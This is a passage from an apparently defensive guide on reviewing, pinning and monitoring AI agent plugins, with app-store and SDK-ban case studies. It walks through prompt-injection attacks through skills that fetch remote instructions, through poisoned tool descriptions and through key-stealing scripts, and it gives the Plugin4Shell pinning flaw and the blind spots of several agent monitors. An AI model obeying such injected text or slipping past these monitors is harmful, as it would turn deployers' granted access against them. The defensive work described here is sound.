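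A developer can make the switch without touching the app. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many of the apps claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching, but could also generate explicit sexual images from photos that users uploaded. They worked roughly like this:

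1. A user downloads the app, and the app contacts the network's server.
2. The app tells the server where the user came from, which language they use and a unique identifier.
3. The server decides whether the user gets the innocent version or the explicit one.

Nobody outside the network knows all the criteria, but one seems to be whether the user arrived through a related advert on Meta's platforms. A reviewer who opened the app without clicking the advert might have seen only the innocent version. Checking each update would not have helped either, because the app already contained everything it needed to display both versions.

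On 16 October 2026 Apple added guideline 2.5.19. It bans hidden, dormant and undocumented features and requires an app's functions to be clear to both users and reviewers, according to *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), from the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. A developer who tries to conceal such features in the app's compiled code, for example by scrambling it, can lose the app and the developer account. Apple's announcement focuses more on apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, points out that the announcement and the published rules differ in wording.

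Little of this is new, since Apple's April 2026 guidelines already banned hidden features in almost identical terms, under a different number. Tsai argues that App Review cannot defend against bait-and-switch apps and can only punish them afterwards. That seems too sweeping given the 22,000 rejections, but it is largely true when developers make the switch through a server. A clearer rule may deter some developers and make it easier to act against the rest, but reviewers still can't see what a server will send after they approve an app.

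A remote tool server could treat reviewers differently too. OpenAI asks suppliers for a test account when a plugin requires sign-in, so a dishonest supplier would know which account the reviewers were using. Reviewers should also open an ordinary account without telling the supplier, and repeat some of the tests from it a few weeks after approval.

### The dispute over app-generating tools

In 2026 Apple's restrictions on running new code led to a dispute over Replit, Vibecode and other tools that build apps from a user's written description. Such a tool may let the user try the new app immediately. If the app runs inside the tool, the tool gains functions that Apple's reviewers never saw. Guideline 2.5.2 forbids this even if the functions are harmless. Apple has good reason to object, since a developer could otherwise avoid review by submitting an empty tool and supplying the real app later.

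Developers of related products object that Apple applies the rule too broadly. In *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection for Educational Coding App*, the developer of Kodogram, a platform for learning to program, complains that Apple rejected it twice. Users can see and edit all the code before running it, as the exception for teaching requires. They can also share and copy one another's programs. Apple may have seen this as a way of distributing apps, though the developer presents it as part of the teaching.

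*Rejected for Guideline 2.5.2* describes a case closer to AI plugins, an app whose users share templates made up of form fields and a prompt for an AI model. The app inserts what the user types into the prompt and sends the completed prompt to a server, where the model answers. Apple rejected the app because it "allows users to install apps created by other users". The developer replied that no code reaches the phone and suspected that the reviewers had misunderstood the word "install".

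The developer is right that a template is not literally executable code, but a new template can give the app a new function, so Apple's reviewers had reason to worry. A skill is a more serious case of the same problem, because its text directs a model that may be able to open files and send mail. If a plugin hub copied guideline 2.5.2 word for word, developers could make the same argument about every skill that loads its instructions from a website. The hub would do better to follow the Mac rule and cover anything that changes what the plugin does.

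Despite the dispute, Apple did not relax guideline 2.5.2 in its latest revision. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists the seven changes of October 2026, and none is to that guideline. Developers can still offer generated apps through a web browser, which Apple recommends for ideas that don't suit its store. This keeps the new code out of the reviewed app, but it is less convenient for users and doesn't help developers whose products depend on running generated apps inside the reviewed one.

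### Remote instructions and repository takeovers

AIR, which sells protection for agent plugins, has published three findings about changes after approval. The figures below are its own, and it has a commercial interest in making the danger look large.

For the first, AIR built a malicious skill to show how easily an attacker could reach agents. The skill passed scanners and, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, spread to more than 26,000 agents. It linked to outside content that AIR could change after the scan. A dishonest supplier could use the same method:

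1. The supplier publishes a skill that tells the agent to follow the latest guide on a certain web page.
2. A reviewer opens the page, finds ordinary advice and approves the skill.
3. The supplier rewrites the page to include a harmful instruction.
4. The next time the agent uses the skill, it reads the new page and may follow it, using the access that the deployer has already granted.

The files in the skill's folder do not change, so scanning them again would find nothing. The figure of 26,000 is best treated as the number of agents the skill could have given new instructions. AIR writes that it "seized control" of them, but some models would have refused and some agents had little access to misuse.

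Anthropic's directory already bans remote instructions of this kind. The ban is harder to apply to honest suppliers who want an agent to read a product's current manual, because the model can take any sentence in the manual as an instruction. Suppliers can avoid the problem by including a copy of the manual in the package and updating the two together. When a task needs live information, such as an exchange rate, a tool that returns only a number is safer than a web page of text.

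AIR's second finding concerns skills that agents fetch from a repository, an online project folder on a site such as GitHub. An attacker can take over a repository by stealing its owner's login. Sometimes it is easier to register an account name that the owner has given up. If a hub still lists the old address, the attacker can put different files there, and users receive them under a name they trust.

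AIR counted 925 skills affected by repository takeover, with 134,000 agents using them. It calls the skills "hijacked", but the figure is best read as a count of exposed skills, because a skill that an attacker could take over may never have carried an attack. Hubs can stop attackers from taking over a skill by registering an abandoned account name if they record the permanent ID number that a site such as GitHub gives each account, since the next person to register the name gets a different number. The number stays the same when an attacker steals the account's login, so hubs also have to check what the account publishes.

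### Pinning, file hashes and Plugin4Shell

Pinning fixes an installation to the exact version that someone reviewed. A version number alone is a weak pin, because on some hubs a supplier can put different files under the same number. A file hash is stronger. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. With a common method called SHA-256, these two words give strings that begin:

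```
hello  →  2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
Hello  →  185f8db32271fe25...
```

Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. A deployer can therefore calculate a package's hash when approving the package and again when an agent installs it. If the hashes match, the agent has received the reviewed files.

Git, the system that most software projects use to record changes, also gives each saved version a hash based on its contents. Plugin marketplaces use this hash to tell an agent which version to install. AIR's third finding, which it named Plugin4Shell and published on 17 September 2026, was that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not check whether they had received that version.

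An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this by giving malicious files a label that looked like the approved hash. When the agent requested that hash, it received and installed the malicious files, while the marketplace's record still showed the approved version. According to AIR, the attack required no action from the user and could give the attacker access to everything on the computer that the agent could reach.

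The attack depends on control of the repository, so not everyone who used these agents was in immediate danger. AIR's description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem is unconvincing, since its own finding on repository takeovers came earlier. But the flaw matters particularly to careful deployers who relied on pinning, because they could review a plugin thoroughly, pin it correctly and still get different files.

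A marketplace can block one form of the attack by accepting only projects hosted on sites that refuse labels that look like hashes. AIR says that in practice this means GitHub, so the marketplace would exclude projects on other sites that the agents officially support. This restriction would not protect Gemini CLI, which had a different form of the flaw. A complete fix has to be in the agent, which must check that the files it received match the pinned version and stop if they don't.

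AIR advises users to update their agents and states that customers using its marketplace and filter were not affected. A deployer can protect itself without buying either product by keeping its own copy of each approved package and using a separate program to compare the installed files with that copy. This check works even if the agent's own check is faulty. The deployer can also test a new release of the agent by trying to install a harmless plugin whose files don't match the pin.

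### Why a hash cannot fix a remote tool server

A deployer can only hash data it has. When a tool server runs on the supplier's machines, the deployer never receives the server's program and can't tell when the supplier replaces it. The deployer can still save and hash the server's list of tools, including their descriptions and accepted inputs. If the list changes, the host can block the server until someone has looked at the difference.

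Checking the hash of the tool list catches a poisoned tool description but not a change in what the server does. Suppose the payroll office has approved expense-check, whose currency server receives an amount, a currency and a date. The supplier could start selling those details to a data broker without changing the tool's description. The server could also start adding a sentence to its answers telling the agent to forward the whole receipt. In both cases the hash would stay the same.

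| What the deployer pins | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | A new version that the supplier has announced | Different files under the same number |
| Hash of the package | Any change to the files in it | Changes to linked web pages and later downloads |
| Hash of a remote server's tool list | New tools; changed descriptions or inputs | Changes to the server's program, its use of data and its answers |

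If the supplier offers the server's program for download, the deployer can run a reviewed copy itself and pin that version, so the supplier can no longer change the program without notice. The deployer then has to maintain the server, and the program may still depend on an outside service, as a currency converter must for exchange rates.

Otherwise the deployer has to rely partly on the supplier. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes and keep an older version available during review, but the deployer cannot easily check that the supplier complies. OpenAI's daily scans of the tool servers in its directory can find changes to the tools between reviews, but not every change behind those tools. These measures may be enough for a currency converter that receives three harmless details, but a remote server that receives whole personnel files needs a much stronger case for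 approval.

### An update procedure

A deployer can handle updates as follows:

1. Turn off automatic updates. Have agents install plugins only from the deployer's own store of approved packages.
2. Reject any plugin that takes instructions from a web page or downloads programs while it runs. Ask the supplier to put the text and code in the package, where the hash will cover them.
3. Check the hash at every installation, and stop if it doesn't match.
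4. When the supplier publishes a new version, compare it with the approved one line by line. Ask the supplier to explain each change.
5. Repeat the parts of the approval that the changes affect.
6. Give the new version to a few agents first, and keep the old one in case it has to be restored.

Step 4 could be modeled on Apple's rules. Developers must describe every new feature and product change specifically in their notes to Apple's reviewers, and Apple rejects generic descriptions. The release notes that users see can be vaguer about simple bug fixes and security updates. Plugin suppliers could likewise give reviewers the details of a security flaw without publishing them for attackers to use.

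A comparison is quick to read, but a small change in wording can have a large effect. Suppose a new version of expense-check differs from the approved one in two places. Lines that begin with a minus sign are the old text, and lines that begin with a plus sign are the new:

```
- description: Checks emailed receipts.
+ description: Checks emailed receipts. Use for any message about money.

- Send the amount, currency and date to the rates tool.
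+ Send the receipt to the rates tool so that it can find the amount.
```

No script has changed, and a supplier could make both edits to try to make the plugin more helpful. But the first could lead the agent to use expense-check on messages about salaries, and the second would send the supplier a whole receipt instead of three details. The second instruction would fail if the rates tool accepted only those three inputs. If the tool's inputs had also changed, the office would need a new declaration.

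The amount of work to repeat depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Notes that the agent never reads | Read the changed lines |
| A script, or a package that the script uses | Scan the new version, read the changed code and run the ordinary tasks |
| Written instructions or a tool description | Test the plugin with the model again, including the adversarial tasks |
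| Permissions, data sent or network addresses | Get a new declaration and the approval of the plugin's owner |
| The supplier, repository or signing key | Treat the plugin as new, starting with the identity check |

A plugin needs another review when its ownership changes, even if its files are identical. The deployer approved the plugin partly because it trusted the supplier to maintain it, and the new owner will control every future version. The plugin also needs new tests when the agent's model changes.

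Apple uses AI to flag potentially problematic changes in app updates, and a deployer could use a model to do the same for plugin updates. The model should compare the full packages rather than rely on the supplier's summary of the changes.

Suppliers can also spread a change over several updates, each of which looks reasonable. One update might let a plugin read a second mail folder, the next let it summarize that folder, and a third let it send the summaries to the supplier for "quality checks". Besides comparing the plugin with its previous version, reviewers should therefore compare it, at least a few times a year, with the last version that had a full review.

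### The cost of delaying a fix

Pinning also delays security fixes, because every agent pinned to a flawed version of a script remains vulnerable until someone approves the repaired one. The danger may increase once the repaired version is public, because attackers can compare it with the old one to find the flaw.

Reviews also take time. If each one takes half an hour, a deployer with 40 plugins that each change once a month would spend 20 hours a month reviewing updates. If nobody has that time, updates will pile up, and staff will be tempted to approve them in batches without reading them.

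Delaying routine updates can help because other people may discover a malicious version first. A deployer that waited a day would have avoided the Python packages from the attacker behind the cloned Paperclip skills. But the cloned skills stayed on skills.sh for weeks after they became harmful, so waiting can't replace a review.

A known flaw changes the calculation. Suppose a company would lose €60,000 in a successful attack. Attackers have a 0.5% chance each day of exploiting the flaw in its current plugin, and there is a 0.05% chance that the supplier's fix is itself malicious. The figures are invented, but they show how to compare the two risks:

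```
expected loss from waiting 7 days    = 7 × 0.5% × €60,000  = €2,100
expected loss from installing unread = 0.05% × €60,000     = €30
```

On these figures, the company should not leave the fix in a queue for a week. Even if one such fix in fifty were malicious, installing it immediately would have an expected loss of €1,200. Delaying a routine update that fixes nothing dangerous does very little harm, so the company can take the time to review it properly.

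The company should still spend an hour on basic checks, which adds only about €12.50 to the expected loss. If an attacker has taken over the supplier's account, the chance that the "fix" is malicious is no longer 0.05% but close to certainty. An attacker may also call an update urgent to hurry it past the reviewers. A fast route for security fixes could work like this:

1. Confirm the flaw and the fix with the supplier, using the contact details in the approval record and not a link in the warning.
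2. Switch off the plugin, or the affected part of it, if the flaw is serious and staff can manage without it for a day.
3. Read the differences between the two versions. Ask the supplier for a version that contains the fix and nothing else, and send any new feature or permission through the ordinary route.
4. Run a short set of tests, check the hash and install the fix.
5. Complete the full review within five working days. If nobody does, the temporary approval expires.

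Switching off the plugin stops the agent from using the flawed version and leaves time to review the new one properly. Without expense-check, payroll staff might have to convert currencies by hand for an afternoon. Switching off a plugin that handles emergency calls could do more harm than the flaw, so the owner should decide in advance how long staff can work without it.

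## Monitoring plugins in use

A plugin whose files never change can still do something new when it handles an unfamiliar document or runs with a different model. Deployers therefore need to keep monitoring plugins after approving them. Google does this for apps with Play Protect, a scanner included on Android phones that use Google's services.

### How Google Play Protect checks apps

Play Protect checks apps from any source, including those from outside Google's store:

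1. When a user installs an app, Play Protect compares it with known malware and looks for suspicious similarities.
2. If Google has never scanned the app, Play Protect recommends a real-time scan. It sends signals from the app's code to Google's servers, which return a verdict. Google (2023) added this step to catch malware whose authors alter each copy so that it no longer matches a known sample.
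3. Play Protect keeps checking apps after installation. Android Authority's *Google Play Protect will now use AI to warn you* describes a feature called Live Threat Detection, which watches how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps. It is meant to catch apps that behave differently on a user's phone than in Google's cloud tests.
4. If Play Protect finds a problem, it can warn the user, block the installation or disable the app. It can also remove harmful apps, according to Help Net Security's *Google Play Protect takes on malicious apps with code-level scanning*.

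Play Protect sometimes blocks an app without evidence that it is malicious. If an app comes from a web browser or messaging app and requests permissions that fraudsters often abuse, Play Protect can stop the installation. In 2025 this rule blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps.

Google has reported steep growth in both scans and detections:

| Year | App scans a day | New malicious apps found outside Google Play |
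|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 billion | Over 5 million, in the first months of real-time scanning |
| 2024 | Over 200 billion | Over 13 million |
| 2025 | Over 350 billion | Over 27 million |

The first column counts scans, not different apps. Google says its fraud protection covers 2.8 billion devices, so 350 billion scans a day would average about 125 per device. Most must therefore be repeat checks of the same apps.

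Like the stores' rejection totals, the 27 million detections don't show what share of malicious apps Google caught. The count could also rise because attackers make more variants of the same program. Google's figures leave out how many harmless apps Play Protect flagged and how many detections were due to an SDK.

### Finding an SDK's hidden data transfers

An SDK that collects too much data can look normal to a scanner on the phone because it uses permissions that the user gave the app and connects from the app's own process. The code that sends coordinates to a map service may closely resemble the code that sends them to a data broker. Whether the transfer is acceptable depends on what the user agreed to and what the recipient does with the data, and a scan of the code can't reveal either of these.

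Outside researchers find such transfers by inspecting traffic on a phone they control. EFF used this method on BidMachine's SDK, and other researchers used it to expose the SDK of a company called Measurement Systems. It works roughly like this:

1. The researchers set the phone to trust their own security certificate, so that a proxy can decrypt and record its traffic. As EFF did, they alter the app if its traffic is still unreadable.
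2. They give the phone distinctive data, such as an invented contact or an unusual location.
3. They use the app and search the traffic for that data, including encoded versions of it.
4. They trace each transfer to an SDK by its destination, or by running the SDK alone in a blank test app.

Google could not do this on everyone's phone without reading people's private traffic. A deployer has more freedom, because it usually controls the machines that run its agents and can route their traffic through its own proxy.

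### Where to watch a plugin

A deployer can watch plugins from three places: the agent's log of its own steps, a gateway program that passes messages between agents and tool servers, and the operating system. The operating system handles system calls, which are programs' requests to open a file, start another program or connect to an address.

| What to watch | Agent's log | Gateway | Operating system |
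|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments (inputs) | Yes | Yes, for tool servers | Not usually in readable form |
| Files opened | Only those the agent opens itself | No | Yes |
| Programs started | Only the agent's own commands | No | Yes, including programs that a script starts |
| Network destinations | Those named in a command or call | Tool servers only | Yes, for every program on the machine |
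| Credentials used | Sometimes | Those it holds for tool servers | When a program opens a file of credentials |
| Changed tool descriptions | If the agent saves old versions | Yes | No |

The agent's log is the easiest record to collect, but it omits what happens inside a script. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a citation-checking skill that has the agent run a script called sync_cache.sh. The script uploads the user's private keys for logging in to other computers, then performs the expected check. The agent's log contains one successful command, while the system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an outside address.

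Organisations often install a gateway so that each agent does not need its own list of servers and credentials. A gateway is also a good place to record and block calls. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes one that logs every tool call, limits the number of requests and searches arguments for known attack patterns. But a gateway can't detect a skill's script reading files on the user's computer. Available products also cover few types of threat. Of the 38 categories in *MCP-38*, Akto's proxy covered four and Promptfoo's covered three.

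The choice of gateway can also affect how exposed an agent is to attack. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven gateways, some of which show the agent every available tool at once, while others have it search for the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, both kinds completed ordinary tasks about equally well, but attacks through malicious tools succeeded much less often with the search-based gateways, where the agent may never read a poisoned tool description and so can't follow it.

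System calls cover the most activity on the deployer's own machine, but they reveal little about attacks that only change text. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten detectors on recorded agent sessions. Its main measure was how often a detector gave a malicious session a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. For attacks that secretly copied data into a log, detectors averaged 58.6% using the agent's messages and tool lists, and 97.6% using system calls. For attacks that planted a false reference in text the agent retrieved, detectors averaged 90.6% using messages and tool lists, and 70.3% using system calls. Using both kinds of evidence gave the best average for 11 of the 12 types of attack.

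None of the three places shows what a remote tool server does with data after receiving it.

### What monitors catch and miss

Monitors also have to allow for variation in the model's behaviour. Bühler and colleagues had the same agent check the same citations three times. It searched Bing and DuckDuckGo in only one run. Nobody was attacking it, and all three runs gave the right answer, so a rule that flagged every new website would have raised a false alarm.

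Researchers have tested several ways of separating such variation from attacks. AgentSpy checks system calls against fixed rules, such as "never open a private key". King and colleagues trained detectors on examples of harmless and malicious sessions. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) presents SHIELD, a live monitor for tool servers that behave well at first and then start returning false answers. In *MCP-Guard*, Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a proxy that checks text for known attack patterns and then uses a small trained model.

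| System | Test set | Attacks caught | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpy | 25 runs with a malicious instruction, 25 without | 14 of the 18 that the agent carried out | None in the 32 runs without an attack | No significant slowdown |
| King and colleagues' detector based on Llama 3.1 | 1,871 tool-server sessions, 731 of them malicious | 98.1% | 2.6% of the other sessions | Verdict only after the session |
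| SHIELD | 360 tasks, six models | Attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7% | 7.7% of harmless calls | Milliseconds for the first two checks; an optional third needs a model |
| MCP-Guard, first two stages | A fifth of 5,258 samples, held out from training | 94.0% | 2.7% of harmless samples | 49 milliseconds |

The 2.7% for MCP-Guard follows from its published precision and recall. The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because each system was tested on different attacks and each result measures something different.

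AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 clean runs, but with so few runs the true rate could still be as high as 9%. Its four misses were all the same attack, in which a script added the attacker's address to a software project's settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent anything there, so it broke none of the rules. Bühler and colleagues designed AgentSpy to audit a skill in isolation, so its results may not hold for the more varied work of a real office.

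Choosing suitable rules matters more than choosing the software that applies them. AgentSpy runs Falco, a widely used program for monitoring system calls, with custom rules. When King and colleagues applied a version of Falco's default rules to their recordings, every session triggered an alarm. The defaults suit servers, where starting a command shell or writing a hidden file is suspicious, but coding agents do both all the time.

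King and colleagues' results also show why scanning can't replace monitoring. Cisco's scanner for tool servers, which examined only the lists of tools, caught 15.9% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the others. In 52 of the 82 malicious server versions, the list of tools was identical to the original, so no scan of the list could have found the attack. The Llama-based detector did far better, but it had been trained on the same types of attack used in the test.

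SHIELD uses a server's early answers as a baseline and checks later ones for missing fields, unusual numbers or implausible content. It often misses attacks in which a server returns genuine data about the wrong thing. For example, if an agent asked for the euro rate and a currency server returned the real rate for Swiss francs, the answer would have the right form and a believable value. Attacks of this kind still succeeded 74.0% of the time with SHIELD running.

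A language model can catch more attacks, but with more false alarms and longer delays. When Xing and colleagues added GPT-4o-mini to MCP-Guard as a third stage, the share of attacks missed fell from 6.0% to 0.5%. The false-alarm rate rose from 2.7% to about 6.4%, and the average delay rose from 49 to 506 milliseconds.

### From false-alarm rates to daily alerts

A false-alarm rate that sounds low can overwhelm an office. Suppose that a company's agents complete 500 tasks a day with 20 tool calls each, and that its monitor has SHIELD's average false-alarm rate:

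```
tool calls a day               = 500 × 20        = 10,000
false alarms a day             = 10,000 × 7.7%   = 770
review time at 3 minutes each  = 770 × 3 / 60    = 38.5 hours
tasks with no false alarm      = (1 − 0.077)^20  ≈ 20%
```

The company would need about five people to read the alerts. If one call a day were malicious and the monitor caught it, that alert would be one of 771. A monitor that blocked every flagged call would interrupt four tasks in five. That figure assumes false alarms are independent. They would probably cluster around a few plugins, so fewer tasks would be interrupted and the cause would be easier to fix.

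Judging whole sessions produces fewer alerts. If each task is one session, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% means 13 false alerts a day. However, each alert may take longer to investigate, and it arrives too late to prevent the harm.

The company can also base its limit on false alerts on how much time staff have to review them. If staff can review 20 alerts a day, the monitor can wrongly flag at most 0.2% of the 10,000 calls. The simplest way to get closer to that rate is to write rules for each plugin based on its declaration. Expense-check has one declared address, so a connection to any other is worth an alert, but the same rule would be useless for a plugin that searches the web. The monitor should also group alerts with the same cause so that a person judges them only once.

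### Which alerts should stop an action

The monitor should stop an action if a single event is strong evidence of a problem and the harm would be hard to undo. A person can review weaker signs later.

| Stop the action | Review later |
|---|---|
| A script opens a private key that the plugin has not declared | A plugin makes twice its usual number of calls |
| A program sends data to an address outside the permitted list | A plugin contacts a permitted address for the first time |
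| A tool's description differs from the approved one | A tool's answers become longer or slower |
| A program tries to gain administrator rights or turn off logging | The agent uses an unusual combination of tools |

Permission limits should already block some of the actions in the left column, but an alert also shows that something tried them. In the attack that AgentSpy missed, the monitor could log the new address in the project's settings for later review and stop the agent if it tried to send code there.

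Alerts left for later review need a deadline, such as the end of the next working day, or nobody will read them. The company should also decide in advance what happens if the monitor fails. Payments and outgoing messages should stop until it works again, but reading public web pages can continue.

When the monitor blocks a call, the host should tell the user as well as the agent. SHIELD returns an error to the agent in place of the suspicious answer. If the agent carries on without that information, the user may get a plausible but incomplete result.

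### The cost to privacy

Google describes Play Protect's real-time scan as analyzing the app's code, but a plugin monitor often has to examine the user's data, because the harm may lie in what the agent sends. If expense-check's currency tool receives a whole receipt, a monitor that records every argument also stores the employee's home address and list of medicines. A gateway can collect such details from every employee in one place, where a thief could steal them or a manager could use them to watch staff. If the monitor uses an outside company's model, that company receives the data too.

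Many checks don't require the company to keep the data. The gateway can confirm that a call contains only an amount, a currency and a date, then record "three fields, as declared" and discard the values. It should remove passwords and access keys before writing anything to the log. Hashing a sensitive value offers little protection when there are few possible values, since someone could, for example, hash every plausible salary and look for a match. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

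System-call records usually omit the contents of files, but a file name such as "dismissal-letter-smith.docx" can itself reveal sensitive information. Removing names can make detection less accurate. When King and colleagues replaced most network addresses and temporary file names with placeholders and retrained their Llama-based detector, its score on types of attack absent from its training fell from 92.2% to 75.9%. A deployer could let the monitor use the full names briefly in memory and store only its verdict, but investigators would then have less evidence if the verdict was wrong.

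### What to log, for how long and for whom

A log entry should let an investigator work out which version of a plugin ran, what it did and which limits applied, without containing the user's documents. For expense-check it might read:

```
Time:          4 December 2026, 10:42:07
Task:          7f31
Plugin:        expense-check, approved hash 9c1e...
Model:         exact version, as recorded at setup
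Tool call:     convert (three fields, as declared)
Destination:   rates.example.com
Files opened:  none
Programs:      none
Credential:    none
Tool list:     unchanged
Decision:      allowed
```

The company can keep sensitive records for less time and show them to fewer people. These periods are a reasonable starting point, though privacy law, employment law or a contract may require different ones:

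| Record | Keep for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries like the one above | Six months | Security staff; the plugin's owner, for that plugin only |
| Full arguments and results, for serious alerts only | 30 days, or until the investigation ends | Two named people acting together, who record their reason |
| Approved versions and tool descriptions | While the plugin is in use, plus one year | Reviewers and the plugin's owner |
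| A list of who has read the logs | One year | Someone outside the security team |

Attacks can take weeks to discover. The cloned Paperclip skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks after they became harmful, so a company that kept its logs for only seven days might not have known which of its agents had run them.

Tool-call entries take up little space. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, 1,000 short file-copying tasks produced about 10,000 log entries and used 7.7 megabytes of memory. Policy checks and logging together added about 0.3 milliseconds to each task. If each of the company's 10,000 daily tool calls produced five entries of that size, a day's log would take about 40 megabytes. System calls are far more numerous. King and colleagues recorded about 3,500 events per session, which would come to 1.75 million a day for the same company. The company could keep the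 raw events for a few days and after that keep only a record of the files, programs and addresses involved.

The company should copy its logs to a separate machine where neither the agent nor its plugins can change them. Staff should know what the monitor records, and managers should not use the logs to judge employees' work. If analysts use a language model to search the logs, that model needs the same protection against injected instructions as one that reviews plugins.

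## Removing plugins and banning suppliers

When an alert or an outside report shows that a package is harmful, someone has to decide how much to block and what to do about the copies already in use. App stores can block one version of an SDK, everything from its supplier, or every app that contains the code. Their bans on two location-tracking SDKs show how well such blocks work.

### Blocking a version, a supplier or every app with the code

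Google's mildest measures apply to single versions. Google's *Using third-party SDKs in your app* sets out a different response for each kind of problem:

| Problem with the SDK version | Google's response |
|---|---|
| The supplier reports that it is outdated or has notable issues | Google warns the app's developer. |
| The supplier reports critical issues | The developer can still release the app with it, but must move to a newer version within 90 days of that release. Google then blocks further releases that contain it. |
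| It may break Google's rules | Google can reject new releases. The developer has to change how the app uses the SDK, switch to another version or remove the SDK. |

The 90 days let a developer publish an urgent fix to its app without replacing the SDK the same day. If the developer of a weather app released such a fix on 1 March, the app would need the newer SDK by 30 May.

These measures apply to new releases, not to apps already on people's phones. When Google warned developers about old versions of mParticle's SDK, it named the data involved, suggested a repaired version and explained how to appeal. But mParticle told its customers that apps already released with the old versions would continue to send it data, so the block would not have affected a developer that never updated its app.

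Wider blocks suit more serious problems:

| What the store blocks | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One version | The supplier has published a repaired version | Installed apps keep the old one |
| Everything from one supplier | The supplier has deliberately abused its access | The supplier can return under another name |
| Every app that contains the code | The code is malicious and has no safe version | Honest developers lose their apps too |

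Root and Polkovnichenko, of the security company Check Point, found malicious code called SimBad in an advertising SDK used by 206 Android apps, which had almost 150 million downloads in total. Google removed the apps, although the researchers believed that the developers had been scammed and did not know what the SDK contained.

### X-Mode

X-Mode Social was an American data broker that paid developers to put its SDK in their apps. If a user gave the app access to the phone's location, the SDK sent X-Mode the precise coordinates and the time. X-Mode sold this data together with the phone's advertising ID. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's later complaint, *In the Matter of X-Mode Social, Inc*, the SDK was in more than 300 apps. X-Mode took in over 10 billion location points a day from these apps and other sources.

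In November 2020 Vice reported that the US military was buying location data collected from ordinary apps. One was a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Privacy International's *Mobile App Monetisation*. The Markup's *Gay/Bi Dating App, Muslim Prayer Apps Sold Data on People's Location* (2022) cites public records of X-Mode's sales to the US Air Force, worth $283,125 in 2019 and $140,000 in 2020. X-Mode had been collecting location data since at least 2018, two years or more before the stores acted.

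Apple and Google banned X-Mode's SDK in December 2020. Google gave developers seven days to remove it, or longer if they asked for time to deal with technical difficulties, according to SecurityWeek's *Data Broker X-Mode Being Booted From Mobile Apps*. Apple gave them two weeks. It had found the SDK in 100 apps by 30 developers, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Ban Apps With X-Mode Tracker That Sells Data* (2020).

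ExpressVPN's *Investigation Xoth* identified X-Mode's SDK in 199 Android apps that had together been downloaded at least a billion times. The code appeared under two names, and the researchers found many of these apps only after discovering the second. By January 2021 Google had removed only 10% of the 199 apps. ExpressVPN took this as a sign of weak enforcement, but an app could stay in the store legitimately by dropping the SDK. A year later, The Markup examined a list of 107 apps that had supplied X-Mode in 2018 and 2019 and found that none still appeared to contain its code.

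Removing the SDK did not end the trade in location data, because app companies can also send the data from their own servers to a broker's servers. Scanning the app will not detect these transfers. Two former employees told The Markup that X-Mode got more data this way than through its SDK, whereas the FTC's complaint treats the SDK as the main source. Apple and Google told The Markup that they prohibit certain sales of user data however the data is collected, but neither explained how it detects transfers between servers.

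In May 2021 X-Mode transferred its business to Outlogic, under a new owner. The owner said it had stopped supplying US location data to military contractors, but it stayed in the location business.

### What regulators added

In January 2024 the FTC announced a settlement with X-Mode and Outlogic, its first with a data broker over sensitive location data. The order became final that April and bars the companies from selling or sharing data about visits to places such as clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters. They must delete the location data they had already collected, and any products made from it, unless they obtain consent or make the data anonymous or non-sensitive. They must also check that their suppliers obtain informed consent. Each violation of the order can cost up to $50,120.

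The order covers data already collected and transfers between servers, which an app store cannot control. It also names the successor company, so the business did not escape it by changing its name. But the order came more than three years after the stores' ban. The FTC alleges that until at least May 2023 the business had no procedure for removing sensitive places from the raw data it sold.

Nine days after announcing the X-Mode settlement, the FTC acted against another location broker, InMarket, according to WilmerHale's *Recent Enforcement Actions Signal FTC Focus on Protecting Location Data* (2024). The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would settle a 2022 case alleging that the app analytics company Kochava sold location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) explains that the proposed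 order would ban most sales of sensitive location data and require checks on suppliers. An article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's website argues that the Kochava order is weaker than the X-Mode order because it neither bans the use of sensitive data nor explicitly forbids keeping data indefinitely.

### Measurement Systems

Measurement Systems, a company registered in Panama, also paid developers to include its SDK. Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman of AppCensus, which tests apps for privacy problems, discovered what the SDK was doing when they noticed that an app called WiFi Mouse was sending out the hardware address of their test router. Android normally requires location permission to get this address, because it can reveal where a phone is. The app had no such permission, but the SDK got the address by exploiting a flaw in older versions of Android.

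AppCensus' *The Curious Case of Coulus Coelib* explains how they traced the data to its recipient:

1. They searched the app's code for the server's name but found nothing, because the SDK stored its text in encrypted form.
2. They looked for other apps that contacted the same server. None of the apps' privacy policies seemed to mention the company behind it.
3. They compared the apps and found one rare code library in all of them.
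4. A post in a developers' forum linked to a Measurement Systems page with instructions for installing that library.

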